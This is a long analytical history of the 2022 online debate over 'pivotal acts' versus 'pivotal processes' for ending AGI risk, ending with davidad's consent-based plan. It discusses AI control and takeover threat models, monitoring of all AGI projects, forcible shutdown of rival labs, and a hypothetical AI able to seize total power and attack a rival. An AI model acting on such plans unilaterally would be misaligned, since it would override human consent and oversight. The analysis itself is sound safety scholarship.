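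Someone else asked whether moving from many centres of power to one makes alignment more likely, and whether a world with one centre of power would be good. Most people would say it would not, especially if they expected American technologists and "their electronic pet" to be in charge. For anyone who shares that worry, a pivotal process would have the advantage of leaving power spread among several institutions after the danger had passed, which the demand for a concrete plan does not take into account.

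In April, a reader had argued that an aligned AGI would choose the best course whatever its owners had intended. The reader repeated this in June and added that an AGI could carry out its plan in a distributed way if that was best. Someone replied that a pivotal process might finish before there was an AGI to consult, and might lead to a world in which nobody builds an autonomous AGI, or in which people build one only after solving alignment.

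The reader accepted this and said that Critch should then base his whole argument on completing a pivotal process before an AGI could help carry out a pivotal act. The question would then be whether such a process was feasible, and the reader was pessimistic. The reader thought a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project was much more likely to solve the technical problem of alignment than any pivotal process was to succeed. People should still think about processes, the reader said, but the reader didn't expect them to find a viable one.

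The deadline makes the demand for a concrete process stricter. A process that would take thirty years to work is no help if somebody builds AGI in ten, and institutions that have to agree with one another are seldom fast. The deadline is also a reason to look first at measures that need few participants and slow AI development, since those would give the rest of the process more time.

Critch doesn't seem to have answered any of this in the thread. In the only comment that appears to be his, he thanks someone for pointing out grammatical mistakes. Bensinger, who wrote the longest reply to the post, welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to any attempt to make pivotal acts harder to discuss.

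## June 2022: Bensinger's case for keeping pivotal acts under discussion

Bensinger posted the same long reply under both the LessWrong and EA Forum copies of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He notes on his LessWrong profile that his comments reflect his own views, not necessarily MIRI's, unless he says otherwise. He began the reply with a pivotal act he considered gentler than melting the world's GPUs.

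### Emulated researchers as monitors

In Bensinger's example, a developer uses AGI to create fast, accurate whole-brain emulations and runs thousands of copies of its best thinkers. The copies monitor AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happens, so nobody has to destroy property on a large scale. Bensinger wanted people to look for acts that do less damage than melting GPUs and, more importantly, need an AI that is easier to align. He thought almost nobody had seriously analysed the alternatives. He said that if the search showed a process was most likely to succeed, humanity should obviously choose it.

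The example involves less destruction, but it still gives enormous power to whoever runs the emulations. They would need to see inside every AGI project, including secret ones, and a local intervention against an unwilling laboratory would still count as force under Critch's definition if it violated property. Yudkowsky had asked Critch what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers, and Bensinger would have to answer the same question about his plan. Another commenter under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* put a similar proposal more bluntly, suggesting that the first human upload be an "AI tzar" who controls all other AI development through extensive surveillance.

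*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, gives reasons to doubt that emulations would arrive in time. To emulate a person, scientists need a scan of how that person's neurons connect and knowledge of the rules by which neurons compute and change. The memo predicts that this will take decades without AGI. That forecast doesn't apply to Bensinger's plan, because he wanted AGI to do the work. But the memo also argues that emulation would probably take more than several months even with a superintelligent AI, because so much of the work is physical.

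The author's estimates for the main stages, assuming that AI removes every bottleneck except the physical ones, are:

- 3 to 12 months to learn the rules, partly because each batch of laboratory-grown neurons takes one to three months to mature;
- 2 to 4 months to scan and emulate at least one mouse and check the result against its behaviour;
- 2 to 4 months to prepare, scan and reconstruct a human brain.

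These stages mostly have to follow one another, so together they take about 7 to 20 months. Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that, at best, there would be a period of three months to two years when only a very few actors had AGI. Bensinger expected an AGI to destroy the world within a few years of some group working out how to build one, unless a pivotal act or process was completed first. The emulations might just arrive in time on Bensinger's figure, but they would be far too late at the lower end of Yudkowsky's range.

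They might also be slower than the plan requires. The author estimates that an emulation would run at up to about five times human speed, whereas Arbital's example of uploaded researchers assumed 10,000 times. Each would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, costing $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Running a thousand copies all year would cost about $175 billion to $700 billion, although cheaper chips would reduce this. Mistakes in the rules for how neurons change could also alter a copy's personality, much as long-term drug use can, which is a serious problem for a plan that relies on trusting particular people. The author admits to not trying very hard to imagine what scanning methods a superintelligence might invent, so the time estimate is least reliable for scanning, the step where Bensinger's plan depends most on AGI.

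### Why he would not search only among processes

Bensinger could have replied that his example was only a sketch and that people should look for better ones. He gave four reasons for not limiting that search to processes:

- He guessed that humanity would need something local and discrete, even if it was much less extreme than melting GPUs.
- He thought the problem was already so hard, and the possible solutions so few, that people shouldn't exclude any more of them.
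- He worried that a preference for processes would encourage elaborate plans whose many steps and actors hide the part that is supposed to save the world, making flaws harder to spot.
- He expected the extra participants to design by committee and cause delays that would doom otherwise promising projects.

Bensinger's guess that humanity needs a discrete act rests on his view of AGI as a sudden and powerful invention, which he and Kulveit had already argued about. His point about scarce options doesn't depend on that view, since someone who thinks humanity can probably manage without a pivotal act may still want a few well-studied ones in reserve. Bensinger accepted that the same reasoning counts against studying only pivotal acts.

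Kulveit complained that people caricature gradual approaches as Rube Goldberg machines, absurdly elaborate devices for doing something simple. Bensinger, who had used the comparison, replied that complexity is a matter of degree. He argued that it makes a plan harder to analyse and adds points where it can fail, so people should count it against a plan, but they needn't always choose the simplest one. This is fair, though having more participants can also expose flaws. A government that has to install pulse devices on its own territory has a strong reason to ask what happens when they misfire, while a small team working in secret can't consult outsiders.

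### Two meanings of "safer"

Critch had written that a process is safer because it can happen piecemeal, without changing the whole world at once. Bensinger replied that "safer" can mean less likely to *cause* a bad outcome or less likely to be *followed by* one. He gave the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which he said banned COVID-19 testing early in the pandemic. The ban reduced the risk that a test would hurt someone, but the lack of testing led to much more harm.

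Suppose a project attempting a pivotal act has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and otherwise ends the danger. If the project holds back, it causes no catastrophe itself, but there is a 60 percent chance that another group's AGI will. Holding back is safer if we count only the harm this project does, but it makes a catastrophe six times as likely overall. If the chance of a catastrophe from other groups were 5 percent, holding back would also reduce the overall risk.

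Bensinger was mildly sceptical that giving up pivotal acts would make people safer even from the projects that gave them up. He was much more sceptical that it would make people safer overall. He wanted Critch to argue for the two claims separately.

Bensinger's distinction exposes a gap in Critch's argument about piecemeal change, which mostly concerns harm the change itself might do. It doesn't answer Critch's argument about racing. Critch had claimed that the intention to shut down rivals makes those rivals take more risks, so giving up the intention should reduce the danger from *everyone's* AGI. In the example, a laboratory that plans an act might raise the chance of a catastrophe from other groups above 60 percent long before it is ready to act. Bensinger did not address that possibility in his reply.

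### When delay helps and when it hurts

In 2022, Bensinger favoured slowing down AI, as long as the methods were sane and non-adversarial. He thought there was probably too little time left to do the alignment research that had to come before AGI, and that slowing the field would allow more of it. But he opposed delaying a careful project once it was building, aligning and deploying its AGI. By then other groups would be close behind, and he expected the careful groups to be much slower than the careless ones.

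Suppose a careful project has 24 months before a careless group deploys a dangerous AGI. It needs 18 months to align its own system and 3 more to carry out whatever action ends the danger, which leaves 3 to spare. If a committee of partner institutions takes 6 months to approve the plan, the project must either finish 3 months late or cut its alignment work to 15 months. Bensinger feared both results and wrote that any unnecessary step for the most careful groups "seems like suicide". A 6-month delay to the whole field before the race began would not cause this problem, because everyone would lose the same amount of time.

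The example also shows that a shared process would be harmless if the institutions that take 6 months to approve the careful project could also hold the careless one back for 6 months, because neither project would fall behind. Bensinger's objection is therefore strongest against arrangements that only conscientious developers join, and much weaker against enforceable regulation, which Critch had hoped outsiders would help to create.

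Bensinger did not want the first AGI projects to rush into a half-baked plan either. He warned them above all not to destroy the world themselves, and not to adopt a plan just because something had to be done. He thought disaster was much more likely if a project improvised a pivotal act at the last minute than if people had spent decades thinking about it. Critch feared that a team that had spent years preparing an act would be impatient to use it. Both fears are plausible, and neither man had evidence about how such teams behave. Having people outside the laboratories do the thinking, without giving any AGI developer a plan to attack its competitors, would partly address both concerns.

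### Whether Critch wanted people to shun the idea

Bensinger objected most to what he took to be a call for social disapproval. He said Critch's posts, especially the first, encouraged people to shun the concept of a pivotal act, along with anyone who thinks humanity needs one or speaks well of some of them. He argued that someone who sees a 10 percent chance that humanity will need at least one pivotal act should promote processes but also try to reduce the stigma around acts, because keeping the stigma means giving up on humanity in that 10 percent of cases. Whether he is right depends partly on how much good the stigma does in the other 90 percent.

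In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch asked for less ambiguous joking about pivotal acts and argued against institutions that plan a forcible one. But he didn't tell anyone to avoid people who favour such plans or to stop analysing the idea, and he set out their argument step by step before disputing it.

The June post gives Bensinger's complaint more support. In it, Critch wrote that humanity "shouldn't advocate for unilateral actors doing that sort of thing", and he said the developers needed for such a project would think like "villains". Someone who believed that a pivotal act might be necessary could reasonably expect to lose friends by saying so. Critch was discouraging advocacy rather than analysis, but Bensinger wanted people to be free to advocate an act too, so they disagreed even setting the exaggeration aside.

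Kulveit doubted that the stigma existed on LessWrong. He agreed that the wider world would view many of these proposals with suspicion if it noticed them. But he said that belief in sudden change and pivotal acts was closer to orthodoxy among LessWrong's readers, and that people who proposed gentler ways of steering were the ones dismissed as too optimistic. He wanted more discussion there of "boring" solutions that most of the world could agree on, and he was happy to discuss much stranger possibilities with everyone else.

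### Candour and trust

Bensinger saw the stigma as part of a larger problem. He thought humanity was endangering itself largely because people kept asking which opinions were respectable and adjusting what they said to influence each other. In his view, they all distorted what they believed in the same direction, making AGI sound more like ordinary business, and others noticed, so it became harder for people to learn from each other. He hoped that if some people spoke as candidly as they would in a civilisation that took AGI seriously, others would copy them. He wanted the best available people to work through scenarios, assign probabilities and compare main plans with fallback plans, even if the best idea sounded terrible when summarised in one sentence.

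One EA Forum reader admitted avoiding the subject of pivotal acts for fear of giving bad actors ideas, and because they assumed people better at mathematics and philosophy were considering it in private. But another reader pointed out that many alignment researchers said little about pivotal acts because they didn't expect to need one. These researchers expected gradual progress, early warnings and several closely matched projects.

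Candour could also do harm. One commenter had warned that advocating a pivotal act would lose the AI safety community the trust of decision makers. Leahy and Gabe later found people reasoning this way about a milder proposal, a pause in AI development. Many of the people they talked to would have liked AGI progress to stop, but advocated only what seemed feasible because they expected an extreme position to damage their credibility on everything else. Leahy and Gabe thought too many people were doing this.

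*You aren't in charge of the Overton window*, an essay that builds on another comment by Bensinger, also criticises people who make a weaker claim in public and plan to say what they really think once opinion has shifted. Their plan depends on predicting how opinion will move and controlling their own influence on it. It can also damage the trust it is meant to protect, because an official who discovers that researchers were privately hoping for a pivotal act while publicly asking for modest regulation has good reason to doubt whatever they say next. This is an argument against concealing a belief, but stating the belief openly doesn't make it less alarming, so the commenter's warning still applies to anyone who openly recommends a forcible shutdown.

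Bensinger ended by offering to publicly encourage people to take pivotal processes seriously while stating his odds that one would succeed, and in return he asked Kulveit, Critch and others to do the same for pivotal acts. Kulveit had put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at about 2 to 5 percent, and Bensinger gave similar odds that, if anything saved the future, it would be a process. The bargain was riskier for Critch than for Bensinger, because Critch believed that talk of forcible acts already frightened competitors, while nobody in the debate thought that talk of processes would.

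## By October 2022: Which disagreements were about words and which were about the world

Bensinger proposed a bargain in which each side would state its odds on the other side's favourite kind of plan. The two sides could compare those odds only if they agreed on which plans were acts and which were processes, and they didn't. Arbital classifies a plan by how much it changes the far future. Critch classified it by who carries it out, and Kulveit mostly objected to relying on sudden events. So part of the argument was about words, but the participants also disagreed about facts, and agreeing on definitions would not have settled that.

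Even someone who looked the term up before mid-November 2021 would have found its older meaning, which also covered catastrophes, because the Arbital entry did not yet reflect how people used it.

### Six plans under three definitions

The table sorts six plans by whether they pass Arbital's billion-year test (the strict sense), whether an AGI developer forcibly shuts down all its rivals (the forcible sense), and whether several institutions share the work of reaching safety (Critch's pivotal process). None of the participants drew up such a table, so the verdicts are inferences from their definitions. "Open" means that the verdict depends on further facts or on how the definition is read.

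| Plan | Strict sense | Forcible sense | Pivotal process |
|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory disables all rival hardware | Open: depends on what happens afterwards | Yes | No |
| One developer's emulated researchers monitor all AGI projects | Probably yes | Open: depends on how they intervene | No |
| One state imposes a worldwide shutdown network | Open: depends on whether the network is enough | Open: the state may not be an AGI developer | No |
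| Many states build the same network | Open: also depends on whether many steps count as one act | No for members, open for states that refuse | Yes, if the network is enough |
| States sign a binding treaty against dangerous AGI projects | Open: depends on how long it holds | No for members, open for states that refuse | Yes, if it is enough and no single agency does all the work |
| AGI arrives two years later, with no further plan | No | Open: depends on the method | No |

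Disabling all rival hardware is the plan Critch attacked in April, so it is forcible whatever happens next. It passes the strict test only if the effect lasts or somebody has a way to use the time it gains. If the chip factories soon reopened, MIRI's defenders could truthfully say that it was not a pivotal act, even though people had proposed it to Critch under that name.

Bensinger's June example of emulated researchers resembles the uploads on Arbital's list. Whether the plan uses force depends on whether the researchers break into a dangerous project's servers or persuade its managers to stop. Even a break-in would not meet the forcible sense, which requires shutting down all projects, because it would stop only the dangerous ones.

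*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, from June, counts a shutdown network imposed by one institution as a pivotal act because a single institution does everything. But the network fits poorly with the plan Critch had described in April, because a state imposing it might have no AGI of its own, and it would fire only at equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI, leaving ordinary AGI projects alone. Arbital doesn't settle the case, because it lists a world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies as borderline.

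If many states build the same network, the hardware and its effects may be identical, and Arbital's test doesn't depend on the number of participants. But the test also gives no rule for when a series of steps counts as one act. The steps might make a decisive difference together, but probably none would alone, since no single country's devices would protect the world. Kulveit read the definition as applying to each step separately when he complained that it excluded small shifts that add up.

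Governments can sign a treaty quickly, but negotiating it, ratifying it and inspecting one another's computers is the kind of shared work Critch meant by a process. If they instead give one agency the power to disable computers anywhere, a single institution carries out the whole plan, as in a pivotal act, but with its members' consent. Critch's definition doesn't cover delegated power, though he would probably have accepted it, given his concern with consent.

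The two-year delay fails both the strict test and Critch's, because humanity is no safer at the end of it, however many institutions took part. A voluntary pause and a worldwide cyberattack could produce the same delay, but only the attack would be forcible. In another forum discussion, a commenter complained that gradual proposals, such as regulation or better communication between laboratories, usually gain a few months or years, yet their supporters seem to assume that enough of them would make humanity safe. The commenter wanted supporters of each proposal to state how much time it would gain, under what assumptions, and how it would interact with the others, which would be more informative than arguing over whether to call it pivotal.

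### How the words shifted

"Act" sometimes meant one event and sometimes one actor. In June, Critch objected to one actor, "a single agent-like entity", producing the whole pivot. Kulveit and Bensinger's argument about smooth and sharp turns was about one event. In April, Wentworth's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* had used "act" for several actors too, comparing a unilateral pivotal act with a "multilateral pivotal act" by the major governments. Critch would later have called the multilateral version a process. Wentworth didn't need a new word for it, because he already thought it was a possible goal and doubted only that governments would achieve it.

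Bensinger's reasons for not searching only among processes also mixed the two meanings. He guessed that humanity would need something discrete, which is about events, and he feared design by committee, which is about the number of participants. If ten governments switched on a monitoring system together one night, that would be a discrete event, but it would still involve the kind of committee he feared.

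The meaning of "intention" widened between Critch's two posts. In April, he asked readers to imagine an institution that planned to shut down every other project. In June, he summarised his argument as one about institutions "aiming or willing" to carry out a pivotal act. An institution can be willing to do something in an emergency without planning to, and Alexander had defended only that willingness.

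One commenter on the April post described an extreme emergency in which a team's aligned AI reports that it could gain total power within a millisecond, and that a second project is one day behind and has botched its alignment. The options the commenter thought worth considering included a cyberattack that would stop the rival AI and have no other effect. Someone could choose that attack in such an emergency and still think it a terrible idea to found a company to carry one out. Critch's predictions about hiring and impatience apply only to founding a company for that purpose, but his prediction about fear could also apply to being willing to attack in an emergency.

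Another commenter objected to Critch's phrase "pivotal act philosophy" because it sounded to them as if somebody valued such acts for their own sake. The commenter thought that everyone would be glad if no pivotal act were necessary, and that some people simply believed one might be. Critch's critics mostly shared his preference for consent and regulation but disagreed with him about how likely these were to work.

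People also shifted between discussing an act and advocating one. A participant in the April thread described habitually asking first whether a problem is physically solvable at all, before considering ethics, coordination or most practical concerns. For someone who thinks this way, proposing to melt the GPUs is an early step in a search, not a recommendation. Critch was criticising people who did recommend it. But a listener can't easily tell the two apart. That is why Critch wanted less ambiguous joking, and Bensinger feared that disapproval of the recommendation would stop the search too.

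### Bensinger and aogara in October

In October 2022, Soares published a post about what it means to call an AGI safe. He didn't want researchers to replace the hard problem of building an AGI that can safely end the acute risk period with the far easier one of building a safe but useless AI that they can argue counts as an AGI. A commenter who posts as aogara replied that building an AI to perform a pivotal act was not a good plan, and cited Critch. In aogara's view, safety was an ongoing process with several layers, including monitoring, robustness, alignment and deployment.

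Bensinger agreed with nearly all of this. He thought a successful pivotal act using an AGI would need all the layers defined by Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher whom aogara had cited: models that withstand attackers and unusual situations, ways to detect misuse and unexpected abilities, models that pursue human values, and protection against wider hazards such as cyberattacks. He also accepted that safety was an ongoing process, since an act that merely delayed doom would have failed. He thought the spread of AGI had to stop indefinitely, and he expected a fast, discrete action to begin that process so that nobody destroyed the world the next day.

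"Process" therefore also had two meanings. Critch used it for work shared among institutions, and aogara used it for ongoing work. If one laboratory monitored the world's computers for a century, that would be a process in aogara's sense but not in Critch's. Bensinger could accept that the work would be ongoing without accepting that institutions should share it.

But he did not rule out sharing it. He quoted his earlier reply to someone who found it odd for a few people to make decisions with huge effects on humanity without giving everyone else a say. He had written that a fire department should sometimes put out an immediate fire before asking for everyone's input. He meant this to apply only to preventing something from killing everyone soon, not to curing cancer or ending hunger. He added that governments could be involved without putting their response to a vote of the whole population.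 Fire departments are a slightly awkward example for his side, because the public sets them up and decides their powers long before any particular fire.

Bensinger then asked aogara for a concrete scenario in which things go well and no single actor ever uses AI to do anything sudden and important. He also asked what would stop ordinary consumers from training a world-destroying AGI on a personal computer if cheaper computing power and more efficient AGI techniques eventually made that possible.

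In reply, aogara argued that stronger AI would protect people from weaker AI. Governments and companies would keep a sizeable lead over individuals, so instead of having to prevent every dangerous AGI from being built, they could contain one afterwards by denying it resources and exposing its plans. Somebody would first have to solve the technical problems and persuade the heads of Google, Facebook and other companies able to build AGI that the solutions were necessary. aogara thought this would be hard but not impossible. Ordinary policy, such as controls on computing power, or AI-assisted monitoring might then keep the world safe.

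In October, aogara named Bensinger's emulated researchers and Critch's electromagnetic pulses as examples of such monitoring. In June, Bensinger had offered the first as a pivotal act and Critch had offered the second as part of a pivotal process, but aogara treated them as alternative tools for the same job, to be used once the leading developers were already building aligned systems. Bensinger's plan seemed to aogara much more reasonable than burning all GPUs, although it was still unclear how the emulated researchers would find every project in time, or whether emulations would arrive before dangerous AI.

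The two also agreed that people should discuss pivotal acts more honestly. The idea of one dramatic, perhaps coercive, action that ensures safety forever had put aogara off. If a laboratory built a single AGI that could soon destroy the world, aogara would be much more open to a dramatic act, but the two still disagreed about how likely that scenario was.

### The disagreements that remained

One disagreement was about whether governments are competent. As evidence that they can be, aogara cited the Biden administration's controls on selling advanced chips to China and the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which aogara said had left only eight countries with nuclear weapons (the usual count is nine). But aogara conceded that gain-of-function research was a strong counterexample. Still, aogara thought governments might act forcefully after serious AI accidents, or once mainstream researchers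 and policy leaders believed in the danger, and so wanted to popularise proposals like Critch's early.

The nuclear example shows that states can restrain a technology for decades. But limiting the number of nuclear powers to eight or nine counts as a success only because a country can own a bomb without setting it off. If every misaligned AGI can kill everyone, a regime that allows nine of them has failed. The chip controls restrained a rival country, which is politically easier than restraining one's own companies. Neither example is much evidence about whether governments would stop a profitable project at home.

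They also disagreed about takeoff, the rise of AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bensinger expected a sudden takeoff, while aogara expected AGI to arrive later and several projects to advance together. In the April commenter's emergency, the laboratory's lead is one day, so no outside institution has time to act. If takeoff lasted ten years, governments could respond to early failures. A slow takeoff would make a pivotal act less necessary but also harder, because a laboratory can't easily disable all its rivals when they are nearly as capable.

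Whether defence can keep up with attack is a separate question, and it affects how long any success lasts. Suppose the first AGI able to destroy the world costs $10 billion to train and the cost halves every year. After about 23 years, training one would cost about $1,000, the price of a computer. Containment might still work if it depends on having more computing power than the attacker. One commenter in the discussion of gradual proposals thought that well-coordinated defenders with 90 percent of the relevant computing power could plausibly hold off the rest by denying them resources, hardening infrastructure and threatening retaliation. But the defenders' share matters much less if some fixed level of ability is enough to make, say, an unstoppable pathogen.

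A reader of Critch's April post approached the same problem by imagining a utopia that had lasted billions of years and asking why no superintelligent AI had destroyed it. Perhaps everyone able to build one chose not to, a friendly superintelligence kept hostile ones in check, every computer blocked the dangerous code, or a government strictly limited research and was never replaced by one more favorable to AI. Bensinger was looking for a way to prevent dangerous AGI, and aogara for a way to contain it. One actor or many could succeed at either, so Bensinger and aogara would still disagree even if everyone adopted Critch's vocabulary.

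The last disagreement was about how often a pivotal act would be the only thing that works. In a comment under *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, one reader pictured the future as a page that gets blacker toward the top as AI grows more capable, with a few bright green specks connected to the bottom by thin, zigzag threads. The reader concluded that reaching the specks would mostly require *not* building AGI. People can therefore think that very few paths lead to safety without thinking that those paths require a pivotal act.

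### The odds, and what they imply about discouraging acts

Kulveit described his estimate of 2 to 5 percent for planned pivotal acts as one or two bits more extreme than Bensinger's illustrative 10 percent. Each bit halves the odds, so odds of 1 to 9 (10 percent) become 1 to 18 (about 5 percent) after one bit and 1 to 36 (about 3 percent) after two. Bensinger also gave a figure of 2 to 5 percent, but for pivotal processes.

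Kulveit and Bensinger disagreed widely in practice, although their estimates aren't exact opposites. Kulveit meant acts that people plan as pivotal acts in the way most LessWrong readers imagined them, which leaves out improvised or unusual acts. Bensinger's estimate is conditional on humanity surviving. Both could be right if something that is neither a planned act nor a process usually saves the world, for example if alignment turns out to be easy, but neither man seems to have meant that.

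Nobody worked out what such odds imply about discouraging pivotal acts, but a simple invented model gives an idea. Count only the worlds that some effort could still save. Let *a* be the share of them that need a pivotal act, and assume that a process could save the rest. Discouraging acts raises the chance of success by *g* percentage points in the worlds where a process could work, because laboratories are less afraid of each other and cooperate more. It lowers the chance of success by *l* points in the worlds that need an act, because fewer people have prepared one. Discouraging acts then pays only if

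(1 − *a*)*g* > *al*.

At *a* = 0.1, a gain of 1 point for processes makes up for a loss of 9 points for acts. At *a* = 0.95, a loss of 1 point for acts requires a gain of 19 points for processes. Bensinger had argued that even a 10 percent chance of needing an act was reason enough to reduce the stigma, but on this model he would also have to show that the stigma hurts acts more than nine times as much as it helps processes. If the odds are close to his own, though, even a small loss for acts would be very hard to justify.

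The model leaves out worlds that could be saved either way. It also treats *a* as fixed, although people who succeed in persuading governments might reduce the number of worlds that need an act. It treats every surviving world as equally good, so a permanent dictatorship counts as a full success. And if Critch was right about racing, discouraging acts would help even in the worlds that need one, because calmer rivals would leave a careful project more time to align its AGI. In that case, *l* would be smaller than it looks, or even negative.

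Nobody had measured *g* or *l*, and both depend on what people discourage. Suppose that discouraging all talk of pivotal acts gains 1 point for processes and loses 9 for acts. This helps on balance only if fewer than one salvageable world in ten needs an act. If people discouraged only the advocacy of forcible acts and left the analysis alone, they might still gain 1 point but lose only 2, which would help on balance if fewer than one salvageable world in three needed an act.

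## After 2022: How later safety plans used the distinction

In June 2022, commenters asked Critch for a concrete example of a pivotal process. Other people later proposed most of the candidates. Critch first tried to explain more generally what was wrong with pivotal acts.

### Critch on boundaries and regulation

In August 2022 Critch discussed pivotal acts in terms of boundaries, the lines that separate one person's or institution's responsibilities from everyone else's. He thought effective altruism had done good by encouraging people to feel responsible for distant problems such as global poverty, but that the same habit could lead them to disregard other people's boundaries. Pivotal acts were one of his eight examples, which also included overwork and romances between colleagues. He said little about them except that such a plan would violate a lot of boundaries.

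He also used the idea to explain why effective altruists who take jobs at AI laboratories often fail to get their employers to try to save the world. A major reason, he suggested, is that institutions feel it would be overstepping to make everyone's safety their job. He had found it easier to persuade people to play a part in a pivotal process, in which no single institution has full control.

Some readers preferred a simpler explanation, that the laboratories didn't want to lose money. One reader wrote that taking the danger seriously would mean closing the teams that make AI more capable. If fear of overstepping is the obstacle, a laboratory should accept even an expensive safety measure that affects only its own work. A laboratory protecting its profits should refuse that measure but might accept a cheap one that interferes with other people. Critch offered only his own experience as evidence,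 which doesn't show which explanation is right.

A pivotal act in the strict sense need not violate anyone's boundaries. One commenter in another discussion usually imagined using an aligned AGI to create whole-brain emulations, who would then build an AI to do what humanity would want after long reflection. That AI might persuade the world to step back from danger without deceiving or manipulating anyone. The commenter called this a big ask, because the developers would need enough of a lead to finish before somebody else was about to destroy the world. If they ran out of time, they would have to intervene after all.

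In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), Critch gave a broader reason for opposing pivotal acts. He thought that powerful people or institutions that act on ambitious strategies for the best outcome usually make extinction more likely than if they tried to work well as part of society. He supported pausing the development of superintelligence, but through agreements among individuals, companies and states.

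Critch still accepted coercion by governments. He thought Microsoft had deployed AI recklessly, and he wanted federal agencies to ban it from training large models so that it could no longer compete to build AGI. The ban would affect Microsoft much as if a rival had destroyed its hardware, but Critch presumably found it acceptable because a public authority would impose it under the law.

In the same post, Critch gave humanity less than a 10 percent chance of surviving the next 50 years without a major international effort to regulate AI, and about a 20 percent chance overall. These figures put a lower limit on how likely he thought such an effort was. Let *r* be the chance of an adequate effort and *q* the chance of survival if it happens. Then

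0.2 < *rq* + 0.1(1 − *r*).

*r* would have to be above 11 percent even if regulation guaranteed survival, and above 20 percent if regulation gave a 60 percent chance of survival. Critch called the chance small but worth pursuing, so his preference for processes didn't depend on much confidence in governments.

Critch put the chance of extinction from a single out-of-control AI at 15 to 25 percent. He gave a chance of about 50 percent to a slower disaster, in which individual AI systems obey their owners but humanity gradually loses control of the world economy and then dies from some combination of pollution, resource depletion and war. The network of pulse devices in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* would not prevent this, because it reacts only to rogue AIs, and this scenario might not involve any. Destroying the world's GPUs would prevent both disasters for as long as nobody rebuilt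 them, whatever other harm it did. A pivotal process that dealt with the danger Critch considered most likely would also have to govern how people use obedient AI.

### Soares on what happens afterwards

In October 2022, Soares answered a different objection to pivotal acts, that a small group shouldn't have so much control over the future. He agreed that a competent worldwide collaboration would be better, but he saw none, so he expected the job to fall to whoever happened to be building AGI. He also expected committees to do the job badly.

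But Soares thought it morally imperative that this group not decide how the future goes. He thought it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had been able to fix their morals in place forever, and that the same would be true of any modern company or nation, or of present-day humanity as a whole. He therefore thought the group should end the acute risk period and then leave the future to some process that lets moral views develop. MIRI had separated these two stages in 2017, and Soares added that whoever completes the first has a duty to keep them separate.

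He was fairly hopeful that people would do the second stage well, since they would no longer face a deadline and researchers had already thought about how to hand over the decision. He also argued that anyone able to align an AGI well enough to end the danger would have to be unusually competent and sane, and so would probably want to give other people room to decide. This last argument is weak, because technical skill doesn't obviously make people willing to give up power, and Yudkowsky's 2008 essay on seizing power for the common good suggests that they may sincerely believe they have reasons to keep it.

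The group also couldn't hand over everything at once, because somebody has to go on preventing dangerous AGI while humanity deliberates. Whoever does that keeps a great deal of power.

If rival laboratories believed Soares's promise, they would have less to fear from coming second, which should reduce the racing that Critch described. But they would still face a shutdown, and they would have to trust the winner's intentions and technical judgment.

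One commenter agreed that people today shouldn't lock in their values, but found it hard to accept that future people, if left free to choose, might allow torture. The commenter was most troubled by the offer of an imaginary button that would end all suffering but also impose the commenter's own tastes on everyone forever.

### A plan that many approve and one AI carries out

One detailed candidate for a concrete pivotal process came from davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. The researcher David Dalrymple writes under that name. Kolly and Segerie, who explained the plan in April 2023 after talking to him, described its aim as an AI system that "helps us ethically end the acute risk period" without creating worse risks of its own. In outline, it works like this:

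1. AI systems just short of AGI help people write a formal model of the world, which resembles a very detailed video game that follows scientific laws. People check the model.
2. Language models help the participating parties state their demands in the same formal language. Most demands are prohibitions, such as not increasing anyone's chance of dying, but some describe the pivotal process that the AI should carry out.
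3. Developers train an AI inside the model. Software then tries to prove that the AI's behaviour would meet the demands with at least a certain probability.
4. The parties use a bargaining procedure to choose among several such AIs.
5. The chosen AI acts in the real world for a limited time, perhaps a week, after which people can change course.

The parties would choose the pivotal process themselves. Kolly and Segerie give two examples, "nanobots everywhere or a very persuasive chatbot". Both resemble pivotal acts that people had discussed earlier, but here many parties would have approved the plan before an AI carried it out.

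In August 2023, davidad adopted the term "pivotal process" in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*. One problem on the list, which he linked to Critch's June post, was that pivotal processes require dangerous capabilities, and he agreed that they do. He therefore agreed with Yudkowsky about how powerful the AI had to be and with Critch about who should decide what to do with it.

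He wanted governments to negotiate the goals of the process internationally, but he did not want a world government. He proposed limits on computing power almost everywhere, with monitoring to enforce them, to stop anyone else from deploying an unsafe superintelligence first. He compared large amounts of computing hardware to highly dangerous substances that governments control. Kolly and Segerie added that the major laboratories would have to stop building larger models for at least a year. The roadmap called for a joint commitment from the laboratories by 2028 and an international consortium by 2029.

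davidad also had an answer to Bensinger's worry that a complicated plan would hide its flaws. He expected the AI's plan to be too complicated for people to understand, so they would check the much shorter list of demands, and software would check that the plan satisfied them. This helps only if the list and the model of the world leave out nothing important. One commenter doubted that anyone could prove even a robot factory safe in this way.

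Fairness was on the August list partly for a practical reason. davidad wanted engineers and governments to feel good about the project and to work together without hiding their goals, which would avoid much of the suspicion that Critch had predicted inside a team planning a pivotal act. The proposed method was the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the outcome that maximises the product

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂)…(*uₙ* − *dₙ*),

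where *uᵢ* is the value of the outcome to party *i* and *dᵢ* is the value of what that party gets if talks fail. In davidad's version, if talks fail, a lottery makes one party dictator.

A commenter objected that this would give a few cruel people enormous influence. Suppose a million people bargain, and each values life under an ordinary dictator at 1. One of them is a fanatic who would use the AI to torture everybody else, which each of the others values at −10 million. The one-in-a-million chance that the fanatic becomes dictator lowers the value of the lottery to each of the others from 1 to about −9, so they would count many terrible agreements as improvements. davidad also wanted the AI to respect people's natural boundaries. Applying this rule to the dictator too might solve the problem, but somebody would then have to settle the rule before the bargaining began.

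davidad's plan only partly fits Critch's definition of a pivotal process. Many institutions approve the goals, but a single AI system directs the work, with narrower AIs that it trains for particular tasks. A later review of Kolly and Segerie's explanation, apparently by one of the two, called the result a "true pivotal act", and valued the plan because people could carry out such an act in a somewhat democratic way. "A pivotal act with consent" describes the plan better than either term alone.

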